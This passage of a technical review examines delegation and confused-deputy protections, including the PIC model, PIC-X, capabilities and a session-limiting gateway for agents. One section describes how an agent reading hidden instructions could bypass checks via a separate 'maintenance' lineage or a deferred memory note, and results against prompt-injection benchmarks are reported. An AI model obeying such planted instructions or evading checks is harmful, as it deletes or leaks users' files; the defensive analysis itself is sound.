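2. Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ: authority has not grown.
3. ρᵢ(τᵢ): the two executors satisfy the old step's envelope.
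4. ρᵢ₊₁ ⇒ ρᵢ: any pair that the new envelope allows, the old one allowed too.

The receiving side checks the third condition, since the next executor may not have existed when the previous step ended. Envelopes never widen, so every hop in a valid chain also satisfies the origin's envelope, ρ₀. Gallo concedes that this result, like the one about privileges, follows almost directly from its definition.

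Envelopes combine basic conditions with "and" and "or" but never with "not", because a verifier often can't tell a false condition from one it hasn't seen evidence for. If an envelope required that Bob does not supervise the next executor, an executor could pass by withholding the record that he does. When every condition is positive, withholding evidence can cause a refusal but can't help an executor pass.

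This restriction also makes it easy to check whether a new envelope is narrower. The verifier writes both envelopes as lists of alternatives and checks that each new alternative includes all the conditions of some old one. "A or B" can therefore become "A", and later "A and D", but "A" cannot become "A or B". Because conditions can overlap, the check may reject a harmless change, but it never accepts one that widens the envelope.

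In Gallo's worked example, three employees of a company called Acme request, propose and approve a change. The request starts with the envelope "same organisation", which requires both executors at each hop to belong to one organisation. At the proposal step, the envelope narrows to "same organisation and separation of duty". The new condition requires any approver to act for a different person from the executor just before it. An Acme approver who acts for a third employee passes. Four other attempts fail:

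| Attempted approval | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|
| A second program that acts for the proposer | Both programs act for the same person |
| An approver from another company | The organisations differ |
| An Acme approver that doesn't disclose its organisation | The verifier has no evidence that the organisations match |
| An Acme approver that also carries the right to delete the document | That right is not in the previous context |

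Narrowing privileges alone could not enforce separation of duty, because the proposer and the approver may have identical privileges. But the condition compares only neighbouring steps. If a program acting for a fourth employee reformatted the proposal before it was approved, the verifier would compare the approver with that program, not the proposer, so the proposer could approve the change. Gallo acknowledges that the model doesn't cover separation between distant steps and suggests adding a record of the proposer's class that later steps can't alter.

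Alice's backup would need a different envelope, because "same organisation" would already fail at the hop from her program to Bob's agent. All three companies would also have to use the same classes and agree on who may assign them. Gallo leaves open how to do this and how to translate between companies that classify programs differently.

### How can a computer tell that one step continues another?

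The July paper lets implementers decide how to construct PoR. In September, Gallo proposed one method, which relies on enforcement boundaries. A boundary is a verifier that decides whether to accept each step and signs a record, called a checkpoint, for each one it accepts. For Carol's service, the boundary could be the platform that launches her program.

When the program picks up Bob's job, the boundary makes five checks before it signs anything:

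1. It verifies the checkpoint for Bob's step and confirms that the lineage identifier is the same.
2. It confirms that nobody has already used that checkpoint to continue the lineage.
3. It observes Carol's program picking up the continuation that Bob's step left.
4. It identifies the program and works out its profile.
5. It checks that the authority context has not grown, that the two executors satisfy Bob's envelope, and that the new envelope is no wider than his.

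The new checkpoint contains the results, together with hashes that connect them to the two steps:

- a hash that identifies Bob's checkpoint
- a hash that commits to the details of Carol's step
- the lineage identifier
- the new authority context and envelope
- the profile of Carol's program
- a random number, so that two otherwise identical steps get different checkpoints

The first hash covers everything the boundary signed in Bob's checkpoint, including its context. If an attacker tried to present another valid checkpoint that listed (write, Z) as the predecessor of Carol's step, its hash would not match the one in her checkpoint, even if the details of the two earlier steps were the same.

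Alice's first step has no predecessor, so its checkpoint contains a special marker in place of a hash. An origin gate, the boundary that admits new requests, signs this checkpoint with C₀ and ρ₀.

Carol's program doesn't have to prove possession of anything. The platform can identify the program because it launched it from a packaged copy whose contents it had checked, or "measured", and it can identify the job the program picked up because it delivered that job. A proxy or sandbox that handles all of the program's input could make the same observations. If the boundary identified the program by a key instead, the program would have to prove possession of that key at this step.

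The model still uses keys, because boundaries need them to sign checkpoints. As Gallo puts it, possession moves from the successor to the witness. This could help with AI agents, since an agent without a key can't be tricked into signing something for an attacker, though a misled agent could still misuse whatever its context allows.

The drawback is that other companies have to trust the boundary. Carol's company might run the platform that signs her checkpoints. If the platform signed a context that had grown, a file server with both checkpoints could detect it, but the server could not detect a false statement about which job her program had picked up.

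### What the checkpoints depend on

Gallo makes seven assumptions to show that the construction works:

1. Nobody can forge a boundary's signature or find two inputs with the same hash, and verifiers have the right public keys.
2. Boundaries follow the protocol, carry out all five checks correctly and record which checkpoints they have used.
3. A boundary can see for itself which continuation a step picks up, and picking it up is enough to make the step a genuine continuation.
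4. A boundary can identify an executor and determine its profile without asking it to prove control of a key or anything else.
5. For every condition in an envelope, the boundary can either work out the answer from the profiles or get reliable evidence, and extra evidence never undoes a condition that the boundary has established.
6. Boundaries accept each checkpoint as the predecessor of at most one step, and never reuse a random number.
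7. The origin gate starts the lineage correctly, with a new identifier, the right request and profile, and the context and envelope that policy selected.

Most of the argument depends on whether the boundary can observe the handoff. Gallo says the construction "does not create causal knowledge that the boundary did not have". Observation should be fairly easy if each copy of Carol's program handles one job and then stops. It is harder if an agent reads several jobs into its memory before acting, because the boundary can observe what the agent read but not which job led to a particular write.

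Using each checkpoint only once also has drawbacks. Boundaries that might receive the same continuation need a shared record of what they have already accepted. If the network splits, some of them may have to delay or refuse legitimate work. The rule also prevents Bob from sending one job to two services at once. The core model doesn't require this rule, and a system without it can check each branch separately. However, neither version has a rule for branches that join. If requests from Alice and Dave together caused one write, the model would not determine which context applied. Gallo mentions one cautious option, which is to take only the privileges common to both.

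If a chain starts with an illegitimate request, no later check can fix it. Gallo and Radesca give the example of a thief who snatches Alice's unlocked phone. The thief's request would start a valid lineage with Alice's privileges, and the check at every later boundary would correctly confirm that the chain was unbroken.

Gallo calls the argument for the construction a proof sketch. He offers the launching platform and the proxy as example ways to meet the assumptions, but does not prove that a real system can meet all seven at once.

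### What PIC-X does so far

PIC-X is an open-source implementation of part of the model. It builds on Nitro Agility's *PIC Protocol*, a code library that the company labels experimental. On 25 September, Gallo compared version 0.2.3 of PIC-X with the model and listed the differences.

The implementation does not use the boundary construction. Instead, Carol's program has a key and a credential from an attester, a party that vouches for programs. The credential connects the key to claims about the program, such as its organisation, and the program can choose which claims to disclose. To continue the lineage, the program proposes a new transition, signs it and sends it to a service called the realm. The realm then checks:

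1. the credential and the program's signatures
2. its own signature on the previous checkpoint
3. the hash of that checkpoint, the position in the chain, the lineage identifier and the expiry time
4. whether the disclosed claims satisfy the envelope, which PIC-X calls an execution contract
5. whether the authority context has grown
6. any local policy

If everything passes, the realm signs the next checkpoint. It places the checkpoint inside a "settled token", which the next program needs to continue.

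The software covers some parts of the model much better than others:

| Part of the model | PIC-X version 0.2.3 |
|---|---|
| Authority never grows | Enforced at every transition |
| Envelopes | Conditions on the next program only, joined by "and" |
| The new step continues the old one | Partial: the transition refers to the exact previous checkpoint, but nobody observes the handoff |
| The next program proves possession of nothing | No: it signs with its own key |
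| Each checkpoint has one successor | No: PIC-X deliberately allows branches |
| Connection to a particular request | None |
| Limit on who may receive the token | None by name or key, but the program must have a trusted credential and satisfy the envelope |
| Withdrawal of authority | No check: lineages end when they expire or the realm retires its key |

Restrictions on the next program can require, for example, "organisation = Acme". They can't require the program to have the same organisation as the previous one or to act for a different person, so PIC-X could not enforce separation of duty in the Acme example.

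The most important gap is that PIC-X doesn't observe handoffs, so it can't distinguish a continuation from mere possession of the previous checkpoint. Suppose another company's program finds the settled token for Alice's backup in a log. If the program has a credential from a trusted attester and satisfies the execution contract, it can continue her lineage and write to Y, although Bob never gave it the job. The context still prevents it from writing to Z. Gallo calls the token "bearer-like" among programs that meet these conditions. So far, PIC-X has fully implemented the narrowing of authority, which other systems already had, but only part of the causal link that is supposed to set the model apart.

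This gap can be easy to miss because PIC-X and the papers use "Proof of Relationship" differently. In PIC-X, the term refers to the credential that authenticates the program, whereas in the papers it means that one step continues another. Someone who read only the software's documentation might conclude that PIC-X establishes the causal link.

Gallo plans to add trusted "Execution Contexts" at the point where a program picks up a job. One of these could observe the handoff and sign a receipt that identifies the previous checkpoint, the message and the program. This would bring the model closer to the boundary construction and connect each step to a particular request. If he adds replay protection, it would apply to each delivery, so one step could still have several successors. Version 0.2.3 has neither Execution Contexts, with their signed receipts, nor replay protection.

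Neither preprint reports timings. In their April talk, Gallo and Radesca compared PIC with OAuth Token Exchange and argued that latency is not a problem, because PIC needs "a single network round trip", like a call to an authorization server. In PIC-X, the realm has to approve each transition, so a longer chain would need more of these trips. Gallo and Radesca also announced a paper with ICAR, an institute of Italy's National Research Council, that would test the model in practice.

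## Does continuity do anything that capabilities cannot?

Suppose Dave, one of Carol's customers, may write to Z and Alice may not. Both ask Carol's service for a copy to Z, and the service sends each write to the file server. The server should allow Dave's write and refuse Alice's, but if it checks only whether Carol may write to Z, it will allow both. Gallo bases his case against possession on pairs like this.

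### Two writes that look the same

Gallo treats each use of a privilege as an event (o, r, ℓ), where o is the operation, r is the resource and ℓ is the lineage that led to it. A policy A gives an event the value 1 to allow it or 0 to refuse it. He calls a policy possession-based if the lineage never affects the answer:

A(o, r, ℓ) = A(o, r, ℓ′) for all lineages ℓ and ℓ′

If ℓ is Dave's lineage and ℓ′ is Alice's, then A(write, Z, ℓ) = A(write, Z, ℓ′), so a possession-based policy must allow both writes or refuse both. A policy that allows only Dave's must use some information g about the lineage, with g(ℓ) ≠ g(ℓ′).

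Gallo then argues that no system can have all of these properties:

- Lineage-blind decisions: the answer depends on whether the executor has the privilege, not on which request led to its use.
- Deputies with authority of their own: an executor may have a privilege from another source that the request's authority context lacks.
- Safety from confusion: a request can't cause a later executor to use a privilege that is missing from the request's origin context and comes from elsewhere.

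To prove this, suppose that a system has all three. Carol has (write, Z) from her own source, and Alice's context lacks it. Alice's request causes Carol's service to attempt the write. The server can't use the lineage, so it checks only whether Carol has the privilege. She does, so the server allows the write. The system is therefore not safe from confusion after all.

A designer therefore has to give something up. Gallo considers it impractical to forbid deputies from having their own authority, because real services need it, and unsafe to accept confused deputies. He concludes that decisions should depend on lineage.

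### How much follows from the definition?

Almost all of the result about pairs follows from the definition of "possession-based". A possession-based policy ignores lineage, so it can't distinguish between events that differ only in lineage. In his September paper, Gallo derives the same result from a standard fact about equivalence classes and says that it is interesting because of what it unifies.

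The trade-off theorem is less trivial, but its proof assumes, without listing it as a property, that the server allows a write whenever the executor has the privilege. A server that refused every write would ignore lineage, let Carol keep her authority and never wrongly allow Alice's write. Nobody would want such a server, so the assumption is reasonable. The September paper covers this case, stating explicitly that a policy can avoid wrongly allowing Alice's write by wrongly refusing Dave's.

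The July definition also leaves out the executor and the credential it presents. Taken literally, the definition implies that a server that treats Carol differently from Bob already uses information beyond the operation and the resource. The argument works best if the executor and credential are the same in both events, and the September paper adds them to the description of an event, which narrows the claim. If Dave's job came with his own token for Z and Alice's came with none, a server could tell Carol's two writes apart by checking the token.

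Gallo makes an even larger concession by counting nonces (numbers used only once), timestamps and restrictions on a token's audience or context as information about lineage. A token that comes with such information is "continuity-aware" if the server takes it into account, whether the information travels inside the token or beside it. A macaroon that works only for Alice's backup job would therefore be continuity-aware. The theorems show that a server has to read more than the executor's privileges, but they don't show that PIC is better than a token or capability that supplies the missing information.

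They also set a low standard for that information. Suppose the server allows writes to Z only before noon. If Dave asks at eleven and Alice asks at one, the server correctly allows Dave's write and refuses Alice's, because the two lineages differ in time. If Alice asked at ten, the server would let her overwrite Z. Gallo acknowledged in September that a policy may use finer information about lineage without establishing that one step caused the next.

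### A deputy that never has to choose

Defenders of object capabilities can reply that the trade-off theorem equates having authority with using it for any request. A service that copies only between the references that arrive with each job never chooses between its own authority and a customer's, so Carol's service can keep its own reference to Z and still serve Dave but not Alice.

Gallo accepts this for a single call, which he regards as one hop of continuity. He argues that the protection can fail over several hops if a program keeps a capability to use for other work. But this failure can happen at the first hop, if a program stores references from several jobs and has to pick one. Extra hops alone don't cause it. Alice's reference to Y could pass through ten more contractors, and if each used only what came with the job, the final write would still use authority from Alice.

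It is difficult to write every program so that this never happens. In *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list thread from July, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that the vulnerability cannot occur in a capability system. William Leslie replied that it can, because a deputy can put its own capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. Carol would make this mistake if she numbered her storage locations and let customers send a number. Leslie added that if the deputy instead uses a capability supplied by the client, the client has the necessary authority by definition.

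Mark Miller agreed that a deputy is safe if it lets others designate resources only with capabilities, but he called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies don't satisfy. He thought most of those deputies were safe anyway. As a rule of thumb, he considered a deputy "probably not vulnerable" if it avoids rights amplification, which means combining capabilities to gain authority that none of them gives separately. Miller also suggested two doctoral theses that might contain a formal proof, and Karp found what he was looking for in Fred Spiessens's.

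Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, studied the limits of this protection in a small programming language. Each memory location has an owner, and code may write there only if it runs with at least the owner's authority. They compared two ways to enforce this rule:

- The access-control version checks the code's authority when it tries to write.
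- The capability version prevents code from even obtaining a write capability that it isn't allowed to use.

Both versions stop direct violations of the rule. To model a confused deputy, Rajani and colleagues left a gap in the program where an attacker could insert commands. The capability version stops many attacks in which the attacker explicitly passes the target to the deputy, because the attacker can't obtain the capability to pass on. It doesn't stop all attacks by implicit designation, in which the attacker influences the deputy's choice without passing it the target. For example, Carol's service might have an "archive" setting that saves an extra copy to Z through her own reference. Alice could overwrite Z by turning on the setting, without sending a reference or a file name.

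Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities prevent every attack in their language, but the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They instead propose provenance tracking, which records whose data influenced each value. Tracking only the direct use of data can guarantee safety with fewer restrictions than capabilities need. Even those restrictions become unnecessary if the system also tracks influence through a program's branches, such as the effect of the archive setting.

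Under PIC, the file server refuses the extra copy if it counts as a step in Alice's lineage, because her context lacks (write, Z). The refusal holds even though Carol's code made the wrong choice, which is an advantage over a design that relies on Carol to write her service carefully. But somebody still has to attribute the extra copy to Alice's request rather than to Carol's own archiving.

### Two tokens from one person

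A service can also use the wrong grant when the same user has given it more than one. In Gallo and Radesca's example, the online service uses Alice's backup token instead of the one for summarising a single document for a collaborator. They call this a confused deputy "within the same identity".

The four conditions for a confused deputy in Gallo's July paper don't cover this case, because they require that the user lack the privilege, and Alice is allowed to read all her own files. The September definition covers it because it depends on whether the privilege was in the request's origin context, and Alice's summary request included only one document.

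Capabilities could prevent the mistake if the provider ran each summary in a separate program that held one reference for reading the document and another for sending the result, and couldn't reach the backup reference. But if a single program holds both the document reference and the backup reference and picks the wrong one, the storage service receives a valid reference and returns the files. Alice's protection depends on how the provider has divided up its software, which she probably can't check.

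The same mistake is possible with PIC. The service would have one continuation for the backup and another for the summary, and could present the backup continuation while working on the summary. The storage service would then find an unbroken chain to Alice's backup request, which permits reading every file. If each checkpoint worked only once, the service couldn't reuse one from a backup that had already run, but regular backups keep producing new checkpoints.

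To prevent the swap, the enforcement boundary has to determine independently which job each read belongs to. It could do this if the platform ran each job in a separate program, but then the provider could also prevent the swap by giving each program only the references for its own job. PIC-X version 0.2.3 wouldn't reliably catch the swap, because it doesn't observe handoffs or tie a checkpoint to a particular request.

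Even if the boundary attributes every step correctly, information can leak from one job to another. Suppose the nightly backup leaves copies of Alice's files in the service's memory, and the summary program uses those copies. The backup was allowed to read the files, and the summary job is allowed to send its result to the collaborator. Each act is allowed in its own context, but the collaborator receives material from files that Alice didn't want to share.

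Deville reports a related "patchwork problem", described by Dmitri Zagidulin, in which an agent combines read access from one source with write access from another in a way nobody intended. Gallo's model prevents the agent from merging the two grants into one context, but it doesn't control what happens when the agent reads data in one lineage and writes it in another.

### Is the confused deputy "inexpressible"?

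Gallo and Radesca claimed in April that PIC makes the confused deputy "Not prevented — inexpressible". The July paper limits the claim to valid executions, so Alice might still get Z overwritten some other way. Miller (2019), in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, remarked that most formal models of access control "cannot even talk about confused deputy". Confused deputies are inexpressible in those models too, but that doesn't protect files from them.

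In September, Gallo separated the claim about the model from the claim about the world. The claim about the world needs two premises:

- Complete mediation: every effect that occurs has passed the verifier's check in the lineage to which the system attributes it. No other route to the resource exists.
- Causal attribution: if a request causes an effect, the system attributes the effect to that request's lineage.

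The verifier also has to check the resource the write will actually reach. If the name "Y" is a link to Z, permission to write to Y must not be enough to write to Z.

The theorem is that if a request causes an effect that uses the privilege (o, r), then (o, r) is in the request's origin context C₀. The proof goes as follows:

1. By causal attribution, the effect belongs to a step sₖ in the request's lineage.
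2. By complete mediation, the verifier accepted the effect there. Every transition up to sₖ was therefore valid, and (o, r) is in Cₖ.
3. Contexts never grow, so Cₖ ⊆ C₀ and (o, r) is in C₀.

This rules out confused deputies of every kind, including the two-token case. But the conclusion now depends mostly on the premises, and Gallo doesn't claim that PIC can guarantee them in every system.

### How Hardy's compiler escapes

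The Tymshare compiler shows what happens when attribution fails. The compiler had its own right to write to BILL. If PIC had been in use, the compiler could have treated the write as its own housekeeping and started a new lineage whose origin context included (write, BILL). The billing records would still have been lost, even though every step in the new lineage was valid and the user's lineage, which did not include the write, remained valid too.

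Gallo calls this problem lineage origination. The July paper mentions it as a limitation, and the September paper considers a further condition, origination control, under which only an independent gate can start a lineage and executors have no authority outside those lineages. This condition is close to the restriction on deputies that Gallo rejected as impractical in July, although the gate could still start lineages for Carol's own work. Origination control also isn't sufficient for causal attribution, because a user's request could lead the gate to start a new lineage for the compiler.

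The statistics file, STAT, raises another difficulty. In July, Gallo treated the compiler's write to STAT as the compiler's own act, in its own lineage. But running the compiler causes that write, so the September premise, taken literally, requires the system to attribute the write to the user's request, and the user's context would then have to permit it. If the context included (write, STAT), the user could name STAT as the file for debugging output and overwrite the statistics. A narrower privilege, such as (add an entry, STAT), would prevent this, but the designer would have to identify every such side effect in advance.

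### Influence through stored data

A boundary can attribute a write to a request if it observes Carol's program picking up the continuation from Bob's step. It has much less evidence when the request affects the write through stored data. Suppose Carol keeps a database of nightly copy jobs and allows Alice to add one. Alice enters "copy X to Z", and her request ends. At midnight, a timer starts a new lineage with Carol's authority, and Carol's program reads the entry and overwrites Z. Alice's request caused the write, but no continuation connects the two.

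The connection can also be lost in a queue, a cache, a shared file or a program's memory. A queued message can preserve it by including the continuation for the next step. The connection disappears if the message contains only data, such as the name "Z", and the program that reads it uses its own authority.

Carol could avoid the problem by storing Alice's references with the job instead of file names. The midnight program would then have no reference to Z from Alice. Storing Alice's continuation would also work if the midnight program had to use it. Both solutions depend on Carol's program keeping the customer's authority with the instructions, which the boundary construction alone can't ensure.

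Gallo suggests stronger measures, such as tracking the flow of information through storage and requiring executors to keep no state between requests. A tightly controlled system could also require every outside input that might influence a later effect to arrive through a boundary with a lineage attached, and preserve that lineage in its internal channels. None of these measures would necessarily catch covert channels, in which a program passes information indirectly, for example through the timing of its actions.

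### When an agent reads a hidden instruction

An AI agent has the same problem when it reads a document containing hidden instructions. If Alice authorises only a summary of document d, PIC blocks any deletion the agent attempts as part of that task. An agent that holds only a capability to read d couldn't delete her files either.

Many agents also have their own credentials, which they can use to get around the check. The agent could start a separate "maintenance" lineage and delete the files there. Or it could save "delete the old reports on Friday" in its long-term memory, then find the note during a later scheduled run and treat it as a legitimate task. Requiring executors to keep no state would prevent this but would also rule out long-term memory, which makes many agents useful.

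A hidden instruction also has an author. Suppose Mallory, who isn't allowed to delete Alice's files, has uploaded d to a shared folder. Alice then asks the agent to tidy her files by following the notes in d, and she includes in her context the right to delete them. In the notes, Mallory has listed for deletion some files that Alice wants to keep. If the system attributes the deletions to Alice's request, the verifier allows them because they are within her context. From Mallory's side, this is an ordinary confused deputy problem, because Mallory has used the agent to delete files without having permission to delete them.

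If Mallory's upload was also a request in the system, two requests caused each deletion. Gallo's model assigns every effect to only one lineage, so causal attribution can't hold for both requests and the theorem doesn't apply, a limit Gallo acknowledges. A cautious system could allow only the privileges common to both contexts. It would refuse the deletions, but it would also have to treat everyone who wrote a document the agent reads as a party to the request. Ordinary work might then become impossible, because most of those people have no rights over the reader's files.

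### Older ways to remember what happened

Gallo identifies history-based access control as the closest earlier work. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) proposed it to correct a weakness in stack inspection, which Java and Microsoft's .NET used. Stack inspection limits a program's permissions to those shared by all the code on the call stack, the list of procedures that have started but not finished. When an untrusted procedure finishes, it leaves the stack and no longer limits the permissions of the trusted code that called it. The trusted code can then delete a file whose name the untrusted procedure has changed.

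Abadi and Fournet give each piece of code a fixed set of rights when it loads, based on where it came from, for example. The system also keeps a set of current rights for the running program. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system updates them:

new current rights = old current rights ∩ the code's fixed rights

Running the untrusted procedure therefore reduces the current rights, and they stay reduced after it finishes. The later deletion fails unless the procedure had the right to delete files. Trusted code can explicitly restore rights, but only those in its own fixed set. Banerjee and Naumann point out that history-based control protects callers as well as the code they call, because permissions don't grow when a call returns.

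This clearly resembles Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ. Gallo contrasts PIC, which passes limits forward from step to step, with checks that look back over past callers. That distinguishes PIC from stack inspection, but not from Abadi and Fournet's approach, which also passes limits forward by storing the current rights and updating them as code runs. When parallel threads join, their approach intersects the threads' rights, whereas PIC has no rule yet for lineages that join. Abadi and Fournet also advise caution with shared memory, where influence can escape Gallo's boundaries too.

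A more important difference is that PIC can express delegation to someone with no relevant rights. In the backup example, Bob's program has no rights of its own over X or Y. Under history-based control, the current rights would include neither (read, X) nor (write, Y) once his program had run, so Carol's service couldn't make the copy. PIC lets Alice's privileges pass through Bob because they belong to her request, not to his code. History-based control can also be too strict when nothing is delegated, and Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann describe it as safe but liable to block authorised code.

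Restoring rights also has a parallel in PIC, where a compiler can start its own lineage much as trusted code restores its right to delete a file. In both cases, the system has to let programs do their own work without letting a user choose the target.

Decentralized information-flow control, which Myers and Liskov introduced in 1997, tracks data instead of authority. Data has labels that limit its use, and results computed from it inherit those limits. With suitable labels, it could stop the service from sending the collaborator a summary based on Alice's other files. It could also detect that Alice had chosen the destination in Carol's database. Gallo's contexts can't do either by themselves, because they describe which operations are permitted and not where the data came from.

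Abadi and Fournet considered information-flow control too restrictive and impractical for many general-purpose systems. The problem may be worse for AI agents, since any part of a language model's input can affect its output, and the output might therefore have to inherit every restriction on that input. A compromise may be possible, because Rajani and colleagues prove that freedom from confused deputies is a weaker requirement than full information-flow integrity. A system can therefore prevent confused-deputy attacks without preventing every unwanted influence.

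### What each model depends on

Capabilities can do whatever PIC does if they include the same evidence. Gallo makes the same point in September, when he calls any token or capability system "PIC-compatible" if it establishes the causal link, verifies the executors' profiles and keeps both authority and relational envelopes from growing. PIC's practical advantage is over capability systems that let the deputy choose which authority to use, because the file server can apply the limits of Alice's request even when Carol's program chooses the wrong authority. PIC loses that advantage if Carol's program can also choose which request the write belongs to.

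In his September comparison, Gallo separates what a decision takes into account from what the system guarantees at each hop, and he warns that neither ranks the models by security. The table below adds what each model depends on.

| Model | What the decision reads | What each hop guarantees | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | The token and the requested operation | Nothing beyond a valid token | Nobody steals the token, and its holder uses it for the right request |
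| Key-bound token | The token and proof that the presenter controls the key | The presenter has the right key | The holder protects the key and uses the token for the right request |
| Object capabilities | The reference that carries the message | Nobody can pass on a reference they lack | Deputies use the customer's references for the customer's targets |
| Macaroons | The token and all its conditions | New conditions can only narrow the token | The conditions identify the task, and the holder chooses the right token |
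| Delegation records | Current permissions and delegations | An unbroken chain of delegations is still in force | The records are current, and the service correctly states whom it acts for |
| History-based control | Current rights, which reflect the code that has run | Rights don't grow unless code restores them | Code restores rights only after adequate checks |
| Information-flow control | Labels on the data involved | Results inherit the limits on their inputs | Labels are correct, and the system tracks every relevant flow |
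| PIC | The request's lineage, its authority context and the executors' profiles | The step continues the previous one, and neither authority nor the envelope grows | Complete mediation, causal attribution, trustworthy boundaries and a legitimate first request |

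## Does authority always narrow as it passes down a chain?

In every model so far, a delegate should receive no more authority than its delegator had. PIC writes this as Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, and macaroons achieve it by letting holders add conditions but not remove them. Comparing each grant with the one it came from would catch Bob if he tried to give Carol the right to delete Y, but several grants that each pass this check can still cause harm together.

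### One hundred dollars, spent twice

Suppose Alice lets Bob spend up to $100 on storage for her backup. Bob hires two copy services, run by Carol and Erin, and gives each of them the same permission. Neither grant exceeds what Bob had, so both satisfy set inclusion. Yet Carol and Erin can now spend up to $200 between them, and Bob can still spend up to $100 himself.

Reading a file doesn't use up the right to read it, but spending uses up a budget. A budget therefore needs a conservation rule, which limits the total:

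Bob's remaining budget + Carol's budget + Erin's budget ≤ $100

A server that receives only Carol's chain can't check this, because Erin doesn't appear in it. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegation between agents, has this gap. The budget in each token is a ceiling for that token, and the verifier doesn't track cumulative spending. The protocol records actual costs for audit and leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

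One solution is to split the budget, so that Bob gives Carol $60 and Erin $40 and keeps nothing. *Concordat* (2026), a system for structured sessions between agents, subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving Carol −$50 would have left Bob with $150. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, applies the ownership rules of the programming language Rust to budgets. Spending or splitting a budget consumes the old value and returns new ones, and a program that tries to copy a budget or reuse the old value doesn't compile.

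The compiler can't help when Bob and Carol run separate systems. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes how a timeout can lead to overspending. Bob hears nothing from Carol, assumes her service has failed and takes back her $60. But her service is only slow, and it completes its purchase while Bob spends the refund elsewhere. Together they have spent $120 from a $60 allowance, although Bob's accounts balanced at every step. The refund is safe only if the payment service will refuse Carol's old allowance.

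Splitting can also leave money in the wrong place. If Carol has $20 left over and Erin is $10 short, Erin's purchase fails even though Alice's limit would cover it. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that create other agents, lends each child an amount of "fuel" and returns the loan when the child retires. However, its proven limit applies only to each batch of loans, not to the total used by successive batches.

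A shared counter avoids dividing the money in advance. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents can extract, makes all descendants of a task draw on one ledger. If a parent and child request the same fact, the ledger counts it once. But the limit works only if every use is recorded in the ledger, and two separately approved tasks on the same data can together extract twice as much. A counter for Alice's backup wouldn't stop her from approving a second backup with another $100.

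Bob could instead give Carol a single-use right to spend up to $60. The payment service then has to record which rights it has accepted. A single-use right works well for a known purchase but poorly for a job that requires an unpredictable number of small ones.

Object capabilities handle the problem most naturally. Alice can give Bob a reference to an object that holds the $100 and deducts each payment. Even if Carol and Erin both receive the reference, they share one balance. A macaroon can also enforce a shared balance if one of its conditions requires approval from a shared ledger. PIC's authority contexts can't enforce one alone, because each branch can carry the full spending privilege without violating inclusion.

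### Two permitted acts that leak a file

Suppose Bob's agent may read Alice's private file X and may send email. Neither permission is a problem alone, but together they let the agent email the file to a stranger. Narrower delegation doesn't necessarily help. If Bob gives one subagent the right to read X and another the right to send email, the first could still pass the text to the second.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey and Jain, 2026) studies cases in which every action passes its own check but the actions together violate a policy, sometimes across two separate executions. Pandey and Jain asked nine language models to judge a constructed example. The models almost always approved it when shown one action at a time, but flagged it when shown the two executions together. Pandey and Jain conclude that for some policies a monitor must either compare executions or raise false alarms.

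Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a gateway that remembers what agents have done during a session. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions that the policy prohibits (P). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegator's scope with the scope for the recipient's role:

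S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, P₁ ∪ P₂)

Permissions can therefore only shrink along the chain, while prohibitions accumulate. When an agent proposes an action, the gateway enforces the limits as follows:

1. It looks up the tool's action type, such as "read" or "send externally".
2. It checks that the type, resource and data class are within the agent's scope.
3. It compares the type with those already used in the session, and refuses the action if it would complete a prohibited pair.
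4. It checks the ordered history for longer prohibited sequences.
5. If it allows the action, it adds the type to the history.

The longer sequences matter because an agent could read a file, write its contents somewhere else and then send that copy internally. No pair of these steps is prohibited, but a rule covering all three blocks the sequence. The gateway also checks the agent's identity and budgets, whether the action fits the declared task, and whether a high-impact action has approval. It does not act if it can't reach the audit log.

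Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome if, for each such outcome, the policy lists at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The gateway must also handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, one agent could read X while another sent email, and both checks could finish before either action was in the history.

### How well do the session limits work?

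Muruaga tested the gateway in two ways. For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, the test supplied a session history and an attacker's tool call, and recorded whether the gateway allowed the call. No language model made decisions, so every attack succeeds without the gateway. For AgentDojo, Muruaga ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and inserted the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of task and attack. This simulates a model under the attacker's control, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

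| Test | Successful attacks, without → with the gateway |
|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% → 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% → 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy attacks (200) | 100% → 30% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive attacks (200) | 100% → 0% |
| AgentDojo, sending out data or money | 75–100% → 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% → 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% → 12.1% |

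The gateway did best against attacks that need a combination of actions. Most of the direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent need only one action within the agent's scope, so rules about combinations can't catch them.

The results also depend heavily on the list of prohibitions being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, successful data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. In AgentDojo, four file deletions succeeded because the policy didn't prohibit reading followed by deleting. That policy still had a coverage score of 100%, because the score counts only the harmful outcomes that the policy's author thought to list.

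To measure how much the gateway interfered with ordinary work, Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on 949 combinations of task and attack. The share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a human who could approve such actions. In the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% under the stricter setting. The checks were fast, with 99% taking no more than 0.24 milliseconds.

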